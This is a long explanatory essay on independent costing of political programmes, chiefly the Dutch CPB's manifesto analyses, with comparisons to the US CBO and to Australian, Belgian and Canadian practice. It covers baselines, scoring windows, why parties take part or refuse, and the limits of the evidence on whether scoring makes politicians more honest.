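# Does independent scoring make politicians more honest? The evidence, and what it implies for AI auditors

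## What independent scoring is, and what "more honest" could mean

In independent scoring, a body outside party politics estimates what politicians' proposals would cost, or how they would affect the economy, and publishes the result. The Dutch planning bureau has done this for election manifestos since 1986, and the Congressional Budget Office has done it for bills in the United States since the 1970s. Scoring makes politicians somewhat more honest, in some senses more than in others. It seems to push those who submit to it towards concrete measures and sums that add up, at least for the items and years the scorer counts. It is less clear whether it also leads them to keep more promises or say fewer false things, and some learn to write proposals that suit the scorer's rules. All of this evidence concerns human institutions, so anything it implies for AI systems that check political programmes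 is an inference.

### The scorers

A scorer is any body that is independent of the politicians it assesses and publishes estimates of this kind. The CPB, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, has assessed manifestos the longest. It was founded in 1945 and is publicly funded. It costs the plans of parties that ask and publishes the results side by side in *Keuzes in Kaart* ("Charted Choices"). Three parties took part in 1986, and ten took part in the twelfth edition, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025).

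The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have a source of budget figures other than the president's budget office. By law, CBO's staff must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and they publish about a thousand estimates a year, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). For most tax provisions, they must use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers with its own professional staff. In Washington, these estimates are called "scores". They are advisory, and the budget committees, which enforce the budget rules, may choose not to use them.

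Parliamentary budget offices do similar work for legislatures elsewhere. After an election, Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) reports on a comparable basis what each major party's platform would do to the budget, as in *Major party election commitments* on the 2025 vote. Fiscal councils are a broader category of permanent public bodies that assess a government's fiscal plans free of partisan influence. Some make forecasts, others check whether the government is obeying its deficit rules, and a number cost new policies. In *Fiscal Council Dataset*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted 54 fiscal councils as of the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the global financial crisis. They range in size from three staff to more than 200. The count includes both the CPB and the CBO, so the labels overlap.

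Fact-checkers are a less direct example of independent scoring. They are journalists and researchers who judge single statements and seldom estimate what a whole programme would cost. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries, after a year in which three times as many closed as opened. Fact-checkers matter here because they test a kind of honesty that budget offices mostly don't test.

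### Baseline, scoring window and costing

A costing is an estimate of how a proposal would change the public budget. It is always the difference between two projections, one with the proposal and one, called the baseline, in which policy does not change. The scoring window is the set of years the estimate covers.

Dutch health care shows how much the first of these choices matters. In the CPB's 2025 edition, public spending on health stood at €119.8 billion in 2026 and would rise by €16.1 billion by 2030 under unchanged policy, mostly because of existing commitments and trends. The VVD, a right-wing liberal party, submitted measures that would limit the rise to €6.4 billion. GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Greens and Labour, would let spending rise slightly above that baseline.

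| Health spending, € billion (2026 prices) | Level in 2026 | Level in 2030 | Change from 2026 | Difference from baseline in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 119.8 | 135.9 | +16.1 | 0 |
| VVD | 119.8 | 126.2 | +6.4 | −9.7 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 119.8 | 137.7 | +17.9 | +1.8 |

The last column shows the costing. An opponent who accuses the VVD of taking nearly €10 billion out of health care is right, and so is a VVD candidate who replies that the party would spend €6.4 billion more than today. A voter who doesn't know that they are using different baselines will conclude that one of them is lying.

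Another edition of CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes the agency's baseline as a benchmark that shows how the budget would evolve under existing laws. It should not be read as a prediction, because it follows those laws even when everybody expects Congress to change them. The Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline*, from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives the standard example. CBO had to project that the temporary income tax cuts of 2017 would expire on schedule, because that was the law. A bill to extend the cuts therefore loses a great deal of revenue against this current-law baseline, but it costs nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that temporary laws continue. In 2025, Senate Republicans switched to a current-policy baseline for their tax bill.

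The period a score covers can matter as much. In 2025, GroenLinks-PvdA proposed lowering the maximum income on which people can build up a pension with untaxed contributions. The treasury would collect more tax at first, because fewer contributions would be exempt, but less later, because the taxable pensions would be smaller. CPB economists put the gain at €4.1 billion in 2030 and €0.1 billion in the long run. The party may well have wanted the measure anyway, since it falls on high earners, but a scorer who looked only at 2030 would have credited it with about forty times its long-run gain.

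Which party's platform looks more prudent can also depend on the last year counted. For 2028–29, the last year of Australia's regular four-year budget estimates, PBO put the deficit at A$26.8 billion under the conservative Coalition and A$37.2 billion under Labor. In PBO's longer projection, which runs to 2035–36 and uses a slightly different measure of the balance, Labor's platform improves the budget a little in every year, while the Coalition's worsens it from 2031–32. This is partly because PBO calculated that the Coalition's ceiling on tax revenue would require tax cuts the party had not specified.

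Even neutral estimates are uncertain. CBO (2025) lists six common sources of uncertainty in its scores, including broad legislative language and the way people respond to a new law. CBO analysts also score a bill as written, whatever its authors say they intend. CPB economists largely ignore whether the civil service could carry out a measure in time, so that the parties' intentions stay visible. For that reason, they warn readers not to treat the results as forecasts.

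### Four meanings of honesty

People who say that scoring keeps politicians honest may mean any of four things. The first is that politicians are specific, naming the measure, the amount and who would pay, rather than promising to "invest in care". The second is that their sums add up, so that there is enough money for their promises on a shared baseline. The third is that they make true statements about the country, their opponents and the effects of their own plans. The fourth is that they keep their promises, which nobody can judge until they have had some power to do so.

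A programme's sums can be acceptable even when its policies are vague. In 2024 four Dutch parties agreed on a coalition programme, and members of parliament asked the CPB to analyse it. The CPB projected a deficit of 2.7% of national income in 2028, under the European limit of 3%. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch coalition deal short on detail, big on doubtful cutbacks* (2024) reported that the bureau also said the text consisted largely of ambitions with little strategy behind them, which made a full analysis difficult.

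The opposite happened with the VVD a year later. The CPB calculated that the party's plan, which included a two-year freeze on social security benefits, would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. Eric van der Burg, a VVD member of parliament, then conceded that poverty would go up and added, "We are making different choices," according to DutchNews.nl (2025). The costing appears to have prompted a true and unwelcome statement in the middle of a campaign, but this doesn't show whether the VVD would go through with the freeze.

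A single party can even be specific in one document and vague in another. The CPB costs the list of measures that a party submits, and the manifesto available to voters may differ from that list in content and detail. Evidence that costed plans have become more precise therefore does not by itself show that manifestos have.

Being specific can conflict with keeping promises. It is easier to see that a politician has broken a promise that names a sum and a date than a promise to "do more for pensioners". If scoring makes vague promises precise, the number of visibly broken promises may rise even though nobody has become less reliable. Parties that govern in a coalition also have to give up some promises. The cabinet programme that three Dutch parties (D66, the VVD and the CDA) agreed on in 2026 can at least be compared directly with their separate programmes. All three had gone through the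 2025 costing, and the bureau then analysed the joint programme with the Dutch environmental planning agency in CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026).

Some scorers already grade the parts separately. For the 2025 Canadian election, the Institute of Fiscal Studies and Democracy at the University of Ottawa graded party platforms on a series of tests. The Liberals scored three out of four for using the latest official baseline, but the reviewers noted that their platform set aside no explicit reserve for bad luck (Policy Magazine, *IFSD's Fiscal Credibility Assessments of the Pre-Election Party Platforms*). Separate grades are more useful than one verdict on "credibility", though these cover only the plans and not the parties' later conduct.

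### Why politicians overpromise, and what a neutral estimate could change

The economic argument for scoring is that voters struggle to judge what a manifesto would cost. Working it out takes effort, and because everyone benefits once somebody has done it, hardly anyone has reason to do it alone. Parties could supply the figures, but they will favour whatever view of the economy helps them win, and voters who know this may distrust even sound figures. Bos and Teulings (2011) argue in *Evaluating election platforms* that politicians therefore have reason to promise more than the country can finance, and to spend on particular groups now while leaving open who will pay later.

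The second temptation is stronger than the first because some of the people who will pay cannot vote yet. Viney and Poole (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in Comparative Constitutional Perspective*, treat it as one of two reasons for having independent fiscal bodies. Economists call it "deficit bias", meaning that governments borrow in bad years and then fail to save in good ones. The OECD's rich economies, taken together, ran deficits in virtually every year of the three decades to 2007. The other reason is that governments know more than voters and parliaments do, because government ministries hold most of the expertise.

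A published estimate helps directly when the problem is ignorance. Voters, or more often the journalists who read the tables for them, can see what a promise would cost, and a party with a sound plan can prove it. But when today's voters are content to leave the bill to future taxpayers, a correct figure doesn't remove their motive and can only make the transfer embarrassing. Alonso and colleagues list this among the ways fiscal councils influence policy, because public awareness of the consequences makes imprudent commitments more damaging to reputations. How well that works depends on whether voters, rival parties or the press actually punish anyone.

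Bos and Teulings note that advice is easiest to ignore once it contradicts something a politician has already said in public, so a costing has a better chance of being heeded before an election, while the party is still drafting its manifesto. In The Irish Times' *The price of going Dutch on election manifestos*, Laura van Geest and Johannes Hers, then the CPB's director and its head of public finance, described the result as a "reality check" on promises and warned that parties would favour measures that do well on the published indicators.

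British experience suggests that outside scrutiny alone does not make parties specific. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, has published briefings on manifestos since 1997, based on what the parties choose to say in public. In 2010, with the public finances in crisis, all three main parties were still so vague about their plans that the institute accused them of not being straight with voters. Dutch parties, by contrast, must submit detailed measures if they want their plans costed.

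### The missing comparison

We can't know what scoring has done to Dutch politics because nobody can observe Dutch politics since 1986 without the CPB's costings. Bos and Teulings call this a "non-observable counterfactual". They point out that the major Dutch parties had already agreed on drastic budget cuts at the start of the 1980s, before the first costing. The parties' fiscal seriousness therefore preceded the costings, and may be part of what made them willing to let economists examine their manifestos.

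Comparing years before and after 1986 does not solve the problem, because too much else changed. For example, the three largest parties' share of seats fell from 90% in 1968 to 55% by about 2010. Comparing parties that submit with parties that refuse is also unreliable, because parties that already like detailed budgets are the most likely to sign up. If their plans turn out to be more precise, part of the difference was probably there beforehand. In 2023 only eight parties took part, and the absentees included the far-right PVV and the Socialist Party, according to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023). Some absentees objected to the bureau's models as "neo liberal".

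That leaves mostly indirect evidence. Dutch politicians agree that the costings make a substantial difference, and after a cabinet fell in 2010 the authorities chose an election date that left the CPB just enough time. The politicians' testimony deserves some weight, since they have little reason to praise a procedure that constrains them. But much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the system, and Bos and Teulings themselves worked at the CPB. Better designs are possible when a scorer checks some politicians and not others for reasons unrelated to their honesty, or when researchers can follow the same promise from a costed list into a government's programme. Fact-checking suits the first design best, because a researcher can warn some legislators that checkers are watching and compare what they say with what unwarned legislators say.

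## How the Dutch planning bureau costs a party manifesto

A Dutch party that wants its plans costed spends about three months exchanging lists of measures and draft figures with the CPB. Voters see only the final version, so much of costing's effect on honesty, good or bad, happens before the CPB publishes anything.

### From baseline to publication

The October 2025 edition covered the plans of ten parties for 2027–2030, the next cabinet's term. CPB economists took the baseline from their draft economic outlook for 2026, which combined expected growth and inflation with policies the government had already announced. Without new measures, the deficit would reach 2.5% of GDP in 2030. Every party had to start from the same projection, so none could make its plans look affordable by assuming faster growth.

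Before parties submit anything, the bureau also publishes its rules and methods in a "start note". Bos and Teulings explain that if parties had to guess the method, they would be gambling on which proposals score well. But parties who know the method can look for its weak points. CPB staff do not reveal one party's original proposals to the others, so the party keeps the benefit of its ideas.

CPB economists describe the 2025 steps without giving dates. CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) gives a full timetable for the previous edition, which the bureau had to prepare quickly after the cabinet fell.

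| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | CPB publishes its rules and methods |
| 17 August | CPB publishes the baseline |
| 21 August | Parties submit their lists of measures |
| 14–18 September | CPB staff discuss each list with the party |
| 26 September | Each party receives draft budget effects |
| 29 September | Parties submit a revised list |
| 23 October | Each party receives its full draft results |
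| 25 October | Parties make the last small changes |
| 3–6 November | Each party checks its draft chapter for factual errors |
| 8 November | CPB publishes all parties' results together |
| 22 November | Election |

Parties had only four days between the baseline and the deadline for their lists. The early election was not the reason, because CPB's *Routekaart Keuzes in Kaart* (2019) also shows four days between the updated baseline and the deadline for the scheduled 2021 election, even though it shows thirteen weeks instead of eleven between submission and publication. Parties presumably write most of their measures against an older projection and correct them later.

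Each party deals with one contact person at the bureau. CPB staff ask about every item until it is specific enough to calculate. For example, a party that wants to cut subsidies by €1 billion has to name the subsidies and the amounts. In 2025 staff gave more help with this than before, on the understanding that the party sets the aim and staff only work out the details. Of the complicated measures they had never analysed, they left some out and agreed simpler versions of others with the party. They also ignored nearly all measures worth less than €0.2 billion.

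The finished entries are quite specific. GroenLinks-PvdA would raise the minimum wage by 5.7%, to an average of €18.00 an hour in 2030, and raise state pensions and benefits with it, which adds €5.3 billion to public spending. The party's free childcare plan costs €2.6 billion in 2030 and €3.9 billion a year in the long run. CPB economists add that the shortage of workers could lead to longer waiting lists instead of more childcare.

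The calculation has two stages, so parties receive results twice. Staff first estimate each measure's direct effect on the budget, including the effect of immediate changes in behaviour, such as lower sales after a rise in excise duty. They then run the whole package through models of the economy and of household incomes. Higher taxes on employees, for example, may lead them to demand higher wages, which affects employment and therefore the budget.

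When necessary, CPB staff consult ministries or agencies such as the tax office without naming the party behind a measure. PBL, the environmental planning agency, is an exception, since its staff joined some of the talks with parties in 2025. Until publication, CPB does not disclose which parties are taking part, and no party sees the others' plans. A party that campaigns as the greenest may therefore discover only at publication, when it is too late to change the figures, that a rival would spend more on the environment.

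### The list and the manifesto

In 1986 the CPB costed almost exactly what voters could read, because its staff took the measures from the financial sections of the three manifestos. Bos and Teulings give two reasons for asking parties for a separate list. Parties write manifestos to persuade, and mostly leave out the details that a costing needs. Also, the results come out some months after the manifesto, and by then a party has probably changed some of its proposals in response to the draft figures.

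A separate list also lets a party tell the bureau one thing and voters another. *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), an evaluation of the 2021 edition for the CPB, reports that some interviewees said parties sometimes submit a measure they don't really favour, or leave out one they do. The evaluators question whether this is a serious problem, since party members and journalists can compare the list with the manifesto, and a party that abandons its list after the election damages its reputation. That is plausible for large measures that get press coverage. But the evaluators didn't compare lists with manifestos, so they can't say how common the mismatch is.

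### Changing the plan after seeing the results

Parties get two chances to revise. After seeing the draft budget figures, a party may resize, add or drop measures. After seeing the full results, it may make further changes, which in 2023 had to be marginal. CPB economists regard this as an important benefit of costing, because the figures sometimes reveal unintended side effects. They keep the exchange confidential so that parties can try out ideas without embarrassment.

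This also means a party can't later claim it didn't know the projected effects of its plan. Under these rules, the VVD would have seen in 2025 that its plan raised poverty, but it kept the freeze on benefits. JA21, a right-wing party, kept a package that CPB economists expected to cut total hours worked by 1.4% in the long run, mainly because it made paid work less attractive.

But a party can use the same opportunity to adjust its plan until the numbers look good. Outsiders never see the first version, so they can't tell whether a party has dropped a bad idea or trimmed a sound one to improve an indicator. Bos and Teulings acknowledge that the exchange may leave more room for "strategic and misleading behaviour". Confidentiality also prevents researchers from counting the unworkable promises that costing removes, and that count would be the most direct evidence that costing does any good.

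### What a 20% staff cut requires

A promise to cut central government staff by 20% sounds painless until the party has to specify who would go. Bos and Teulings gave this example in 2011, when about 25% of central government staff worked for the tax office, 30% in the police, prisons and the administration of justice, and 8% on road maintenance or planning new infrastructure. An even cut would take a fifth of the staff from each of these areas. Parties are generally unwilling to do that, and the published tables on safety, infrastructure and public employment would show the losses.

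If a party spared all three groups, more than half of the remaining 37% of staff would have to go. The party may also find that it has counted some savings twice, for example as a general efficiency cut and again as a reduction in overheads. Parties usually end up proposing a much smaller cut.

Bos and Teulings are describing their experience, and they don't report how many parties reduced their cuts or by how much. By 2010 this pressure was no longer enough, because the baseline already contained large cuts and nearly all parties wanted more. The CPB set maximum cuts, and it still caps the staff cuts that parties leave unspecified. In 2023 the cap for central government was 0.5% a year, or €0.4 billion in 2028, and the CPB told parties that the results would not show any loss of service. In 2025 eight of the ten parties included a general cut to the government apparatus. The caps rule out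 unrealistic savings, but they also let a party make a modest cut without saying who it would affect.

### How the scope has grown

In 1986 CPB staff wrote three papers, one per party, 25 pages in all, and published them after the election. From 1989 the results came out before the election. The 2021 edition ran to 370 pages. The average number of measures per party rose from 46 in 1994 to 146 in 2021, though Overvest and colleagues warn that changing definitions make these counts only indicative.

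The early costings covered the budget, the economy over the next cabinet's term and household purchasing power. The bureau added long-run employment in 1989, the environment and mobility in 1994, the long-term public finances in 2002, education and innovation in 2006, and housing in 2010. The 2025 edition also covers climate, nitrogen pollution, the investment climate, and the balance between paid work, unpaid work and leisure. In 2023, however, the bureau dropped its long-term indicators because there was too little time.

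Bos and Teulings explain the report's growth partly by pressure from parties, each of which wants it to cover its favourite subject. A narrow costing also rewards proposals whose benefits it counts and whose costs it leaves out. Wider coverage makes such costs harder to hide, but it takes economists into areas where they know less. In 2010 the CPB declined to judge the effects of more competition in health care because there was no generally accepted evidence, and some of the parties that had proposed the change were furious.

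### What the results leave out

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) describes the costing as a "what-if" analysis, which estimates what would happen if a party could carry out its whole programme without coalition partners. CPB economists say the results are mainly useful for comparing parties, and they consider the direction and relative size of the differences more informative than the exact figures.

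Some figures are first estimates, because the schedule is tight and parties have not always worked out their plans fully. In 2025 staff also left out smaller interactions between measures. The models rely mostly on past data and suit modest changes to existing policy, so the results are least certain for the most radical plans.

The biggest simplification is still the assumption that a party can introduce every measure within one cabinet term, which CPB economists call unrealistic. The tax office and the benefits agencies would need many years to adapt their systems to a major reform. In 2025, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21 proposed overhauling taxes and benefits, and their 2030 results assume that the new systems are in place.

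In its 2023 start note, the CPB told parties that it would usually treat a measure as workable even if that was unlikely, because otherwise its own judgement would have too much influence on what they proposed. It excludes only what is clearly impossible, and mentions serious legal or practical risks in the text. But when it analyses a coalition agreement, it tries to account for the time needed for implementation. A costed manifesto is therefore a better guide to what a party wants than to what it could deliver in four years.

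### What participants say

Politicians say costing affects their own parties more than it affects voters, few of whom read the report. Bos and Teulings quote a 2003 study by van Liedekerke, who wrote that costing makes parties face hard choices they might otherwise miss, and makes party members think twice before proposing something. "Wild politics is weeded out," van Liedekerke wrote. Debate between parties also becomes easier, because they are all used to the same questions about cost and effectiveness. After the 2010 edition, one participant said that "you learn a lot", for example about turning a general idea into a specific proposal.

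Overvest and colleagues heard much the same about the 2021 edition, for which CPB staff costed 1,457 measures from ten parties in three months. They interviewed seven parties, five ministries, four journalists and three outside experts. All four groups thought the main benefit was that parties make themselves be specific about their financial and economic priorities.

The same people had many complaints. Some found the rules unclear or arbitrary. One party left out a temporary measure because it thought the start note ruled it out, then saw that the CPB had costed the same measure for a rival. Some parties felt the single contact person only passed on messages and left little room to discuss substance. Parties thought the bureau had been too strict about the feasibility of some measures, while ministries thought it had sometimes been too generous. PBL ran a separate costing at the same time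 with a different baseline and target year, which caused extra work and made mistakes more likely. The results came out on 1 March, after the party leaders had begun their debates, and the report was difficult for ordinary readers.

The bureau changed some of this in 2025, when it included PBL's climate and nitrogen analysis in its own report and gave parties more help with their measures. The rules are harder to fix, because any rule that keeps out unrealistic proposals will also frustrate somebody with an unusual one.

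These people agree on the main benefit despite their many complaints, which makes their testimony more credible. But much of it comes from people involved in the process. Overvest and colleagues also wrote for the bureau that does the costing. They invited the three parties that had declined to take part in the 2021 costing, but all seven parties they interviewed had taken part.

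## Why parties agree to be scored, and why some refuse

No Dutch law requires parties to send their plans to the CPB. Taking part keeps a party's specialists busy for months and can produce an embarrassing figure just before the vote, yet nearly every party that wanted to govern used to volunteer. Economists explain this by arguing that refusing would suggest a party expected a bad score. That explanation fits Dutch politics fairly well until 2017, and much less well since.

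### The unravelling argument

Suppose that five parties have plans, some of which promise more than they fund. Party A's plan balances, and those of B, C, D and E are short by €2 billion, €4 billion, €6 billion and €8 billion. Voters dislike shortfalls. They know the five figures but not which party has which, unless a party lets a scorer publish its figure. If all five keep quiet, voters can only assume the average, €4 billion, for each.

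Party A gains by disclosing, because voters then see that its plan balances. They also know that none of the other four plans balances, so they now assume that each silent party has the average shortfall of €5 billion. That makes silence worse for B, so B discloses too.

| Parties still silent | Shortfall voters assume for each | Next to disclose (true shortfall) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | €4 billion | A (€0) |
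| B, C, D, E | €5 billion | B (€2 billion) |
| C, D, E | €6 billion | C (€4 billion) |
| D, E | €7 billion | D (€6 billion) |
| E | €8 billion | Nobody |

By the end, E gains nothing from silence, because voters can work out its shortfall by elimination. Economists call this process unravelling. Bos and Teulings, who call it the "revelation principle" (a name most economists use for a different theorem), argue that once costing was established in Dutch politics, new parties could not stay out without signalling to voters that their plans were unsound.

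It doesn't take much to stop the process. Suppose half the voters don't notice who is missing from the published figures and go on assuming €4 billion for any silent party. Once A, B and C have disclosed, voters' average guess about D and E is only €5.5 billion, so D does better to keep quiet than to disclose its €6 billion. Even if every voter notices, D may stay out because of the work and the risk of bad headlines. If these hurt a party as much as another €1.5 billion of shortfall, disclosing is as bad for D as a €7.5 billion shortfall, which is worse than the €7 billion voters would assume if it stayed silent.

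Voters must also trust the scorer and care whether a party's budget adds up. Without trust, a good score proves little and a refusal can look principled. *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* models voters who judge politicians on both competence and whether they share the voters' outlook. Someone who votes mainly on migration may forgive a party a large budget shortfall, and will hardly mind not knowing its size.

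### Participation from 1986 to 2017

Bolhuis (2018), in *Van woord tot akkoord*, a doctoral thesis on the Dutch costings, found that 3 of the 13 parties or groups that sat in parliament and could be re-elected took part in 1986, compared with 11 of 14 in 2017. The 1986 count understates the role of costing, because those three parties held 128 of the 150 seats. By 2010 the participants held 148. Parties that had joined took part again each time they stood, except the PVV, which took part in 2010 and 2012 but not in 2017.

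Parties' reasons for joining only partly match the theory. The SGP, a small Christian party, was very reluctant but felt forced to take part because a direct competitor, ChristenUnie, had decided to, which is almost exactly the unravelling in the example. The Greens joined in 1994 and the Socialist Party in 2002, both as part of an effort to look like serious opposition parties that could one day govern. According to Bolhuis, the Socialists once acknowledged wanting other parties to regard them as politically mature. They seem to have been thinking about future coalition partners at least as much as voters.

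The environmental analysis offers a cleaner test, since parties could have their budgets analysed and still opt out of having their environmental plans analysed. In 2002 three of the eight participants did so. In 2010 and 2012 the planning bureaus made parties accept both analyses or neither, and all the participants accepted both. When PBL ran its own exercise again in 2017, only seven of the eleven took part, and CPB (2023) lists five of eight for the 2023 election. Parties evidently lose less by opting out of the environmental analysis than the budget analysis, probably in part because the voters who would mind most were not going to choose the parties that opt out anyway.

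Parties have also become vaguer about finances in their manifestos. Bolhuis found that the financial sections of five regular participants' manifestos averaged five pages in the 1980s, two in 2010 and one in 2012 and 2017. Lists of measures with amounts gave way to phrases such as "solid public finances". Bolhuis reads this as caution, because a manifesto with few figures leaves journalists little to contradict when the costing appears. Former financial spokesmen of five parties also said they had made choices for the costing that were not in the manifesto and had cleared them only with the party leadership, so the scorer was told more than the parties' own members. In propositions accompanying the thesis, Bolhuis writes that people usually overestimate how well costing disciplines parties.

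### The refusals of 2021, 2023 and 2025

Since 2017 the unravelling has partly reversed. NL Times' *Political parties want higher burdens on companies in election plans* (2021) reported that the PVV, the far-right Forum for Democracy (FvD) and the Party for the Animals (PvdD) refused that year. In 2023 the number of participants fell from ten to eight, partly because the Greens and Labour now counted as one. Volt and JA21 joined for the first time, but the Socialist Party left after six costings in a row, and Denk, which campaigns for minority rights, left after two. Two new parties that were doing well, the farmers' party BBB and Pieter Omtzigt's NSC, also stayed out.

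In 2025 BBB and NSC took part in the CPB's costing of party manifestos. The PVV, the Socialist Party, Denk, PvdD and FvD did not, though all five are on the official candidate lists in Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette. But not every absence is a refusal. The Dutch site Lezerij counted 27 parties in that election, and the CPB said in 2023 that it doesn't have the staff to cost every manifesto.

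The table gives seats at the previous election and at the one in question. It leaves out uncosted parties that had no seats before the election and won only a few.

| Election | Costed parties, total seats | Main parties outside the costing, seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 123 → 111 | PVV 20 → 17, PvdD 5 → 6, FvD 2 → 8 |
| 2023 | 104 → 72 | PVV 17 → 37, NSC 0 → 20, SP 9 → 5, FvD 8 → 3, PvdD 6 → 3, Denk 3 → 3, BBB 1 → 7 |
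| 2025 | 99 → 106 | PVV 37 → 26, SP 5 → 3, FvD 3 → 7, PvdD 3 → 3, Denk 3 → 3 |

In 2023 the parties that had refused costing won more than half the seats, so voters plainly didn't treat refusal as disqualifying. But the results don't show that refusing helps either, because other things decided these elections. The Socialists lost seats when they stayed out of the costing, NSC lost all 20 of its seats after taking part, and D66, which had its plans costed every time, won 24, 9 and 26 seats.

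Most of the refusers' stated reasons concern what the bureau measures. DutchNews.nl's *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* reported that the Socialist leader, Lilian Marijnissen, did not want a tug of war over a percentage point of economic growth. A PvdD spokesman said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money" and that growth is at the heart of many current problems. Omtzigt had long complained that the CPB was too dominant in policymaking. BIJ1 (2022), a small radical-left party, made the fullest case in a pamphlet on its decision not to ask for a costing. BIJ1 argues that costing replaces politics with bookkeeping, and that the calculations leave power with banks and companies because they start from the existing system.

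These objections have some basis, since CPB economists consider their own results least certain for radical plans. But a party whose sums don't add up would give the same reasons, and voters cannot tell whether the objection is sincere. A refusal does not always reflect distrust of the bureau, either. CPB's *Doorrekening fiscale plannen Forum voor Democratie* (2020) estimated what FvD's overhaul of taxes and benefits would do to the budget and to incomes, but not to the wider economy. FvD refused the full costing a year later.

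Parties may also refuse because costing gives their opponents material for attacks. Jaspers's hostile opinion piece *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (2025) describes Frans Timmermans, then leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, attacking the VVD on television because its plans would put more than 150,000 people into poverty. Timmermans had that number because the VVD had submitted its plans for costing. Nobody could produce an equivalent figure for the PVV, which was leading in the polls.

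### Votes, losses and coalition talks

Bolhuis tested three benefits a party might hope to get from costing and found no sign of the simplest, more votes. Between 1986 and 2017, costed parties lost 0.74 seats on average, while uncosted parties gained 2.22. Part of that gap comes from the long decline of the Christian Democrats and Labour, which always took part. Among participants, a party's costing results for unemployment, the deficit, jobs, taxes, spending or purchasing power had almost no relation to its gain or loss of seats, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.10.

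The second possibility was protection against losses. Bolhuis concludes that taking part seems to limit them but describes the evidence as anecdotal, and only one of the six cases fits. In 2017 the pensioners' party 50Plus, which had no costing, promised to return the state pension age to 65 at no extra cost. The CPB had costed that measure at €12 billion for other parties, and 50Plus fell in the polls. In the other five cases the party had taken part, and the costing itself did the damage. In 1994, for example, it emerged that the Christian Democrats would freeze state pensions, and they lost 20 seats. In 2012 the PVV campaigned to leave the European Union but left that out of the plans it had submitted. It lost nine seats and did not take part again. The four parties involved (the Christian Democrats account for two of the cases) would have avoided these embarrassments by staying out, though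 they might have faced others.

The third was a place in the coalition talks. Between 1986 and 2017, 32 of the 60 costed parties that won seats took part in talks on forming a government, compared with one of the 33 uncosted parties that won seats. That one was the LPF, the party of the murdered populist Pim Fortuyn, which won 26 seats in 2002 and was too big to leave out of the talks. A costed party is easier to negotiate with because it has already accepted the method that the CPB will later use on the coalition agreement.

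Still, the gap between 53% and 3% greatly overstates the effect of costing itself. Large, moderate parties are more likely to be invited and also more likely to submit their plans, and Bolhuis did not separate these influences. The Socialist Party had six costings and never entered a national government. Bos and Teulings made a stronger claim for costing in 2011, writing that the PVV's election success and its role in supporting the government of the day would have been unlikely without one. But in 2023, without a costing, the PVV won more than twice its 2012 total.

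After that election, being costed was also no longer a condition for joining the government. *Het doorrekenen van verkiezingsprogramma's komt voort uit een dwaas maakbaarheidsgeloof*, an opinion piece published in Wynia's Week during the campaign, advised BBB to skip the costing. It argued that the other parties could not form a government without BBB anyway, and that skipping it would end the "pernicious tradition" of admitting only costed parties to the talks. Of the four parties in the 2024 coalition (PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB), only the VVD had been costed. CPB's *Analyse budgettaire en economische effecten van het hoofdlijnenakkoord 2025-2028* did put figures on the coalition's joint programme, but voters saw them only after the election.

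The three parties that agreed a programme in 2026 had all had their plans costed, so the old pattern may be returning. The Dutch experience fits a modified version of the unravelling argument, in which it is mainly other politicians who notice when a party declines to be scored. A party has a strong reason to submit its plans if it needs to win over coalition partners. It has much less reason if those partners will never accept it, or if it is so large that they have to.

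### How other countries run manifesto costing

The OECD counts four member countries where independent bodies estimate the cost of election platforms in some form: the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Canada. Britain has only the analyses that a private institute does without being asked.

| Country | Who starts the costing | When voters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The party | Some weeks before the vote, all parties together |
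| Belgium | The law, for the larger parties in parliament | About a month before the vote |
| Australia | The party before the vote; the law after it | When the party releases it, or during the campaign if the party asks then; the compulsory report follows the vote |
| Canada | The party, measure by measure | After the party announces the measure |
| United Kingdom | The Institute for Fiscal Studies | After the manifestos appear |

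Belgium seems to have the strictest rules. A law in force since 2015 requires parties to let the Federal Planning Bureau, the country's counterpart to the CPB, cost their proposals, beginning with the 2019 election. The law addresses outright refusal, but parties submit a list of priority measures rather than a whole programme, so they can still leave out their most expensive promise. Voters can compare the cost of individual promises but can't see whether a party's full programme adds up.

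Australia shows why it matters who does the costing. Under the Charter of Budget Honesty of 1998, parties can ask the Treasury and finance departments to cost their policies in the weeks before an election, and officials always publish the results. This is awkward for the opposition, because the civil servants work for its opponents. In 2010 the conservative Coalition, then in opposition, refused after a leak and hired a private accounting firm. The election produced no majority, and the independents who held the balance of power insisted on Treasury figures. Officials found that the Coalition's plans would improve the budget by A$7 billion to A$11 billion less than it had claimed.

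Parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Office two years later. Outside election campaigns, its staff confidentially cost a party's draft policies as often as it likes. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, sees this as a way for opposition parties to drop untenable promises before they have to govern (WFD 2022). Parties now avoid scrutiny mainly by publishing their costings late. In 2025 Labor published its costings five days before polling day and the Coalition two days before, when millions of people had already voted. The budget office's compulsory report on both platforms came out after the election, too late to inform voters, though it may deter parties that expect to face them again.

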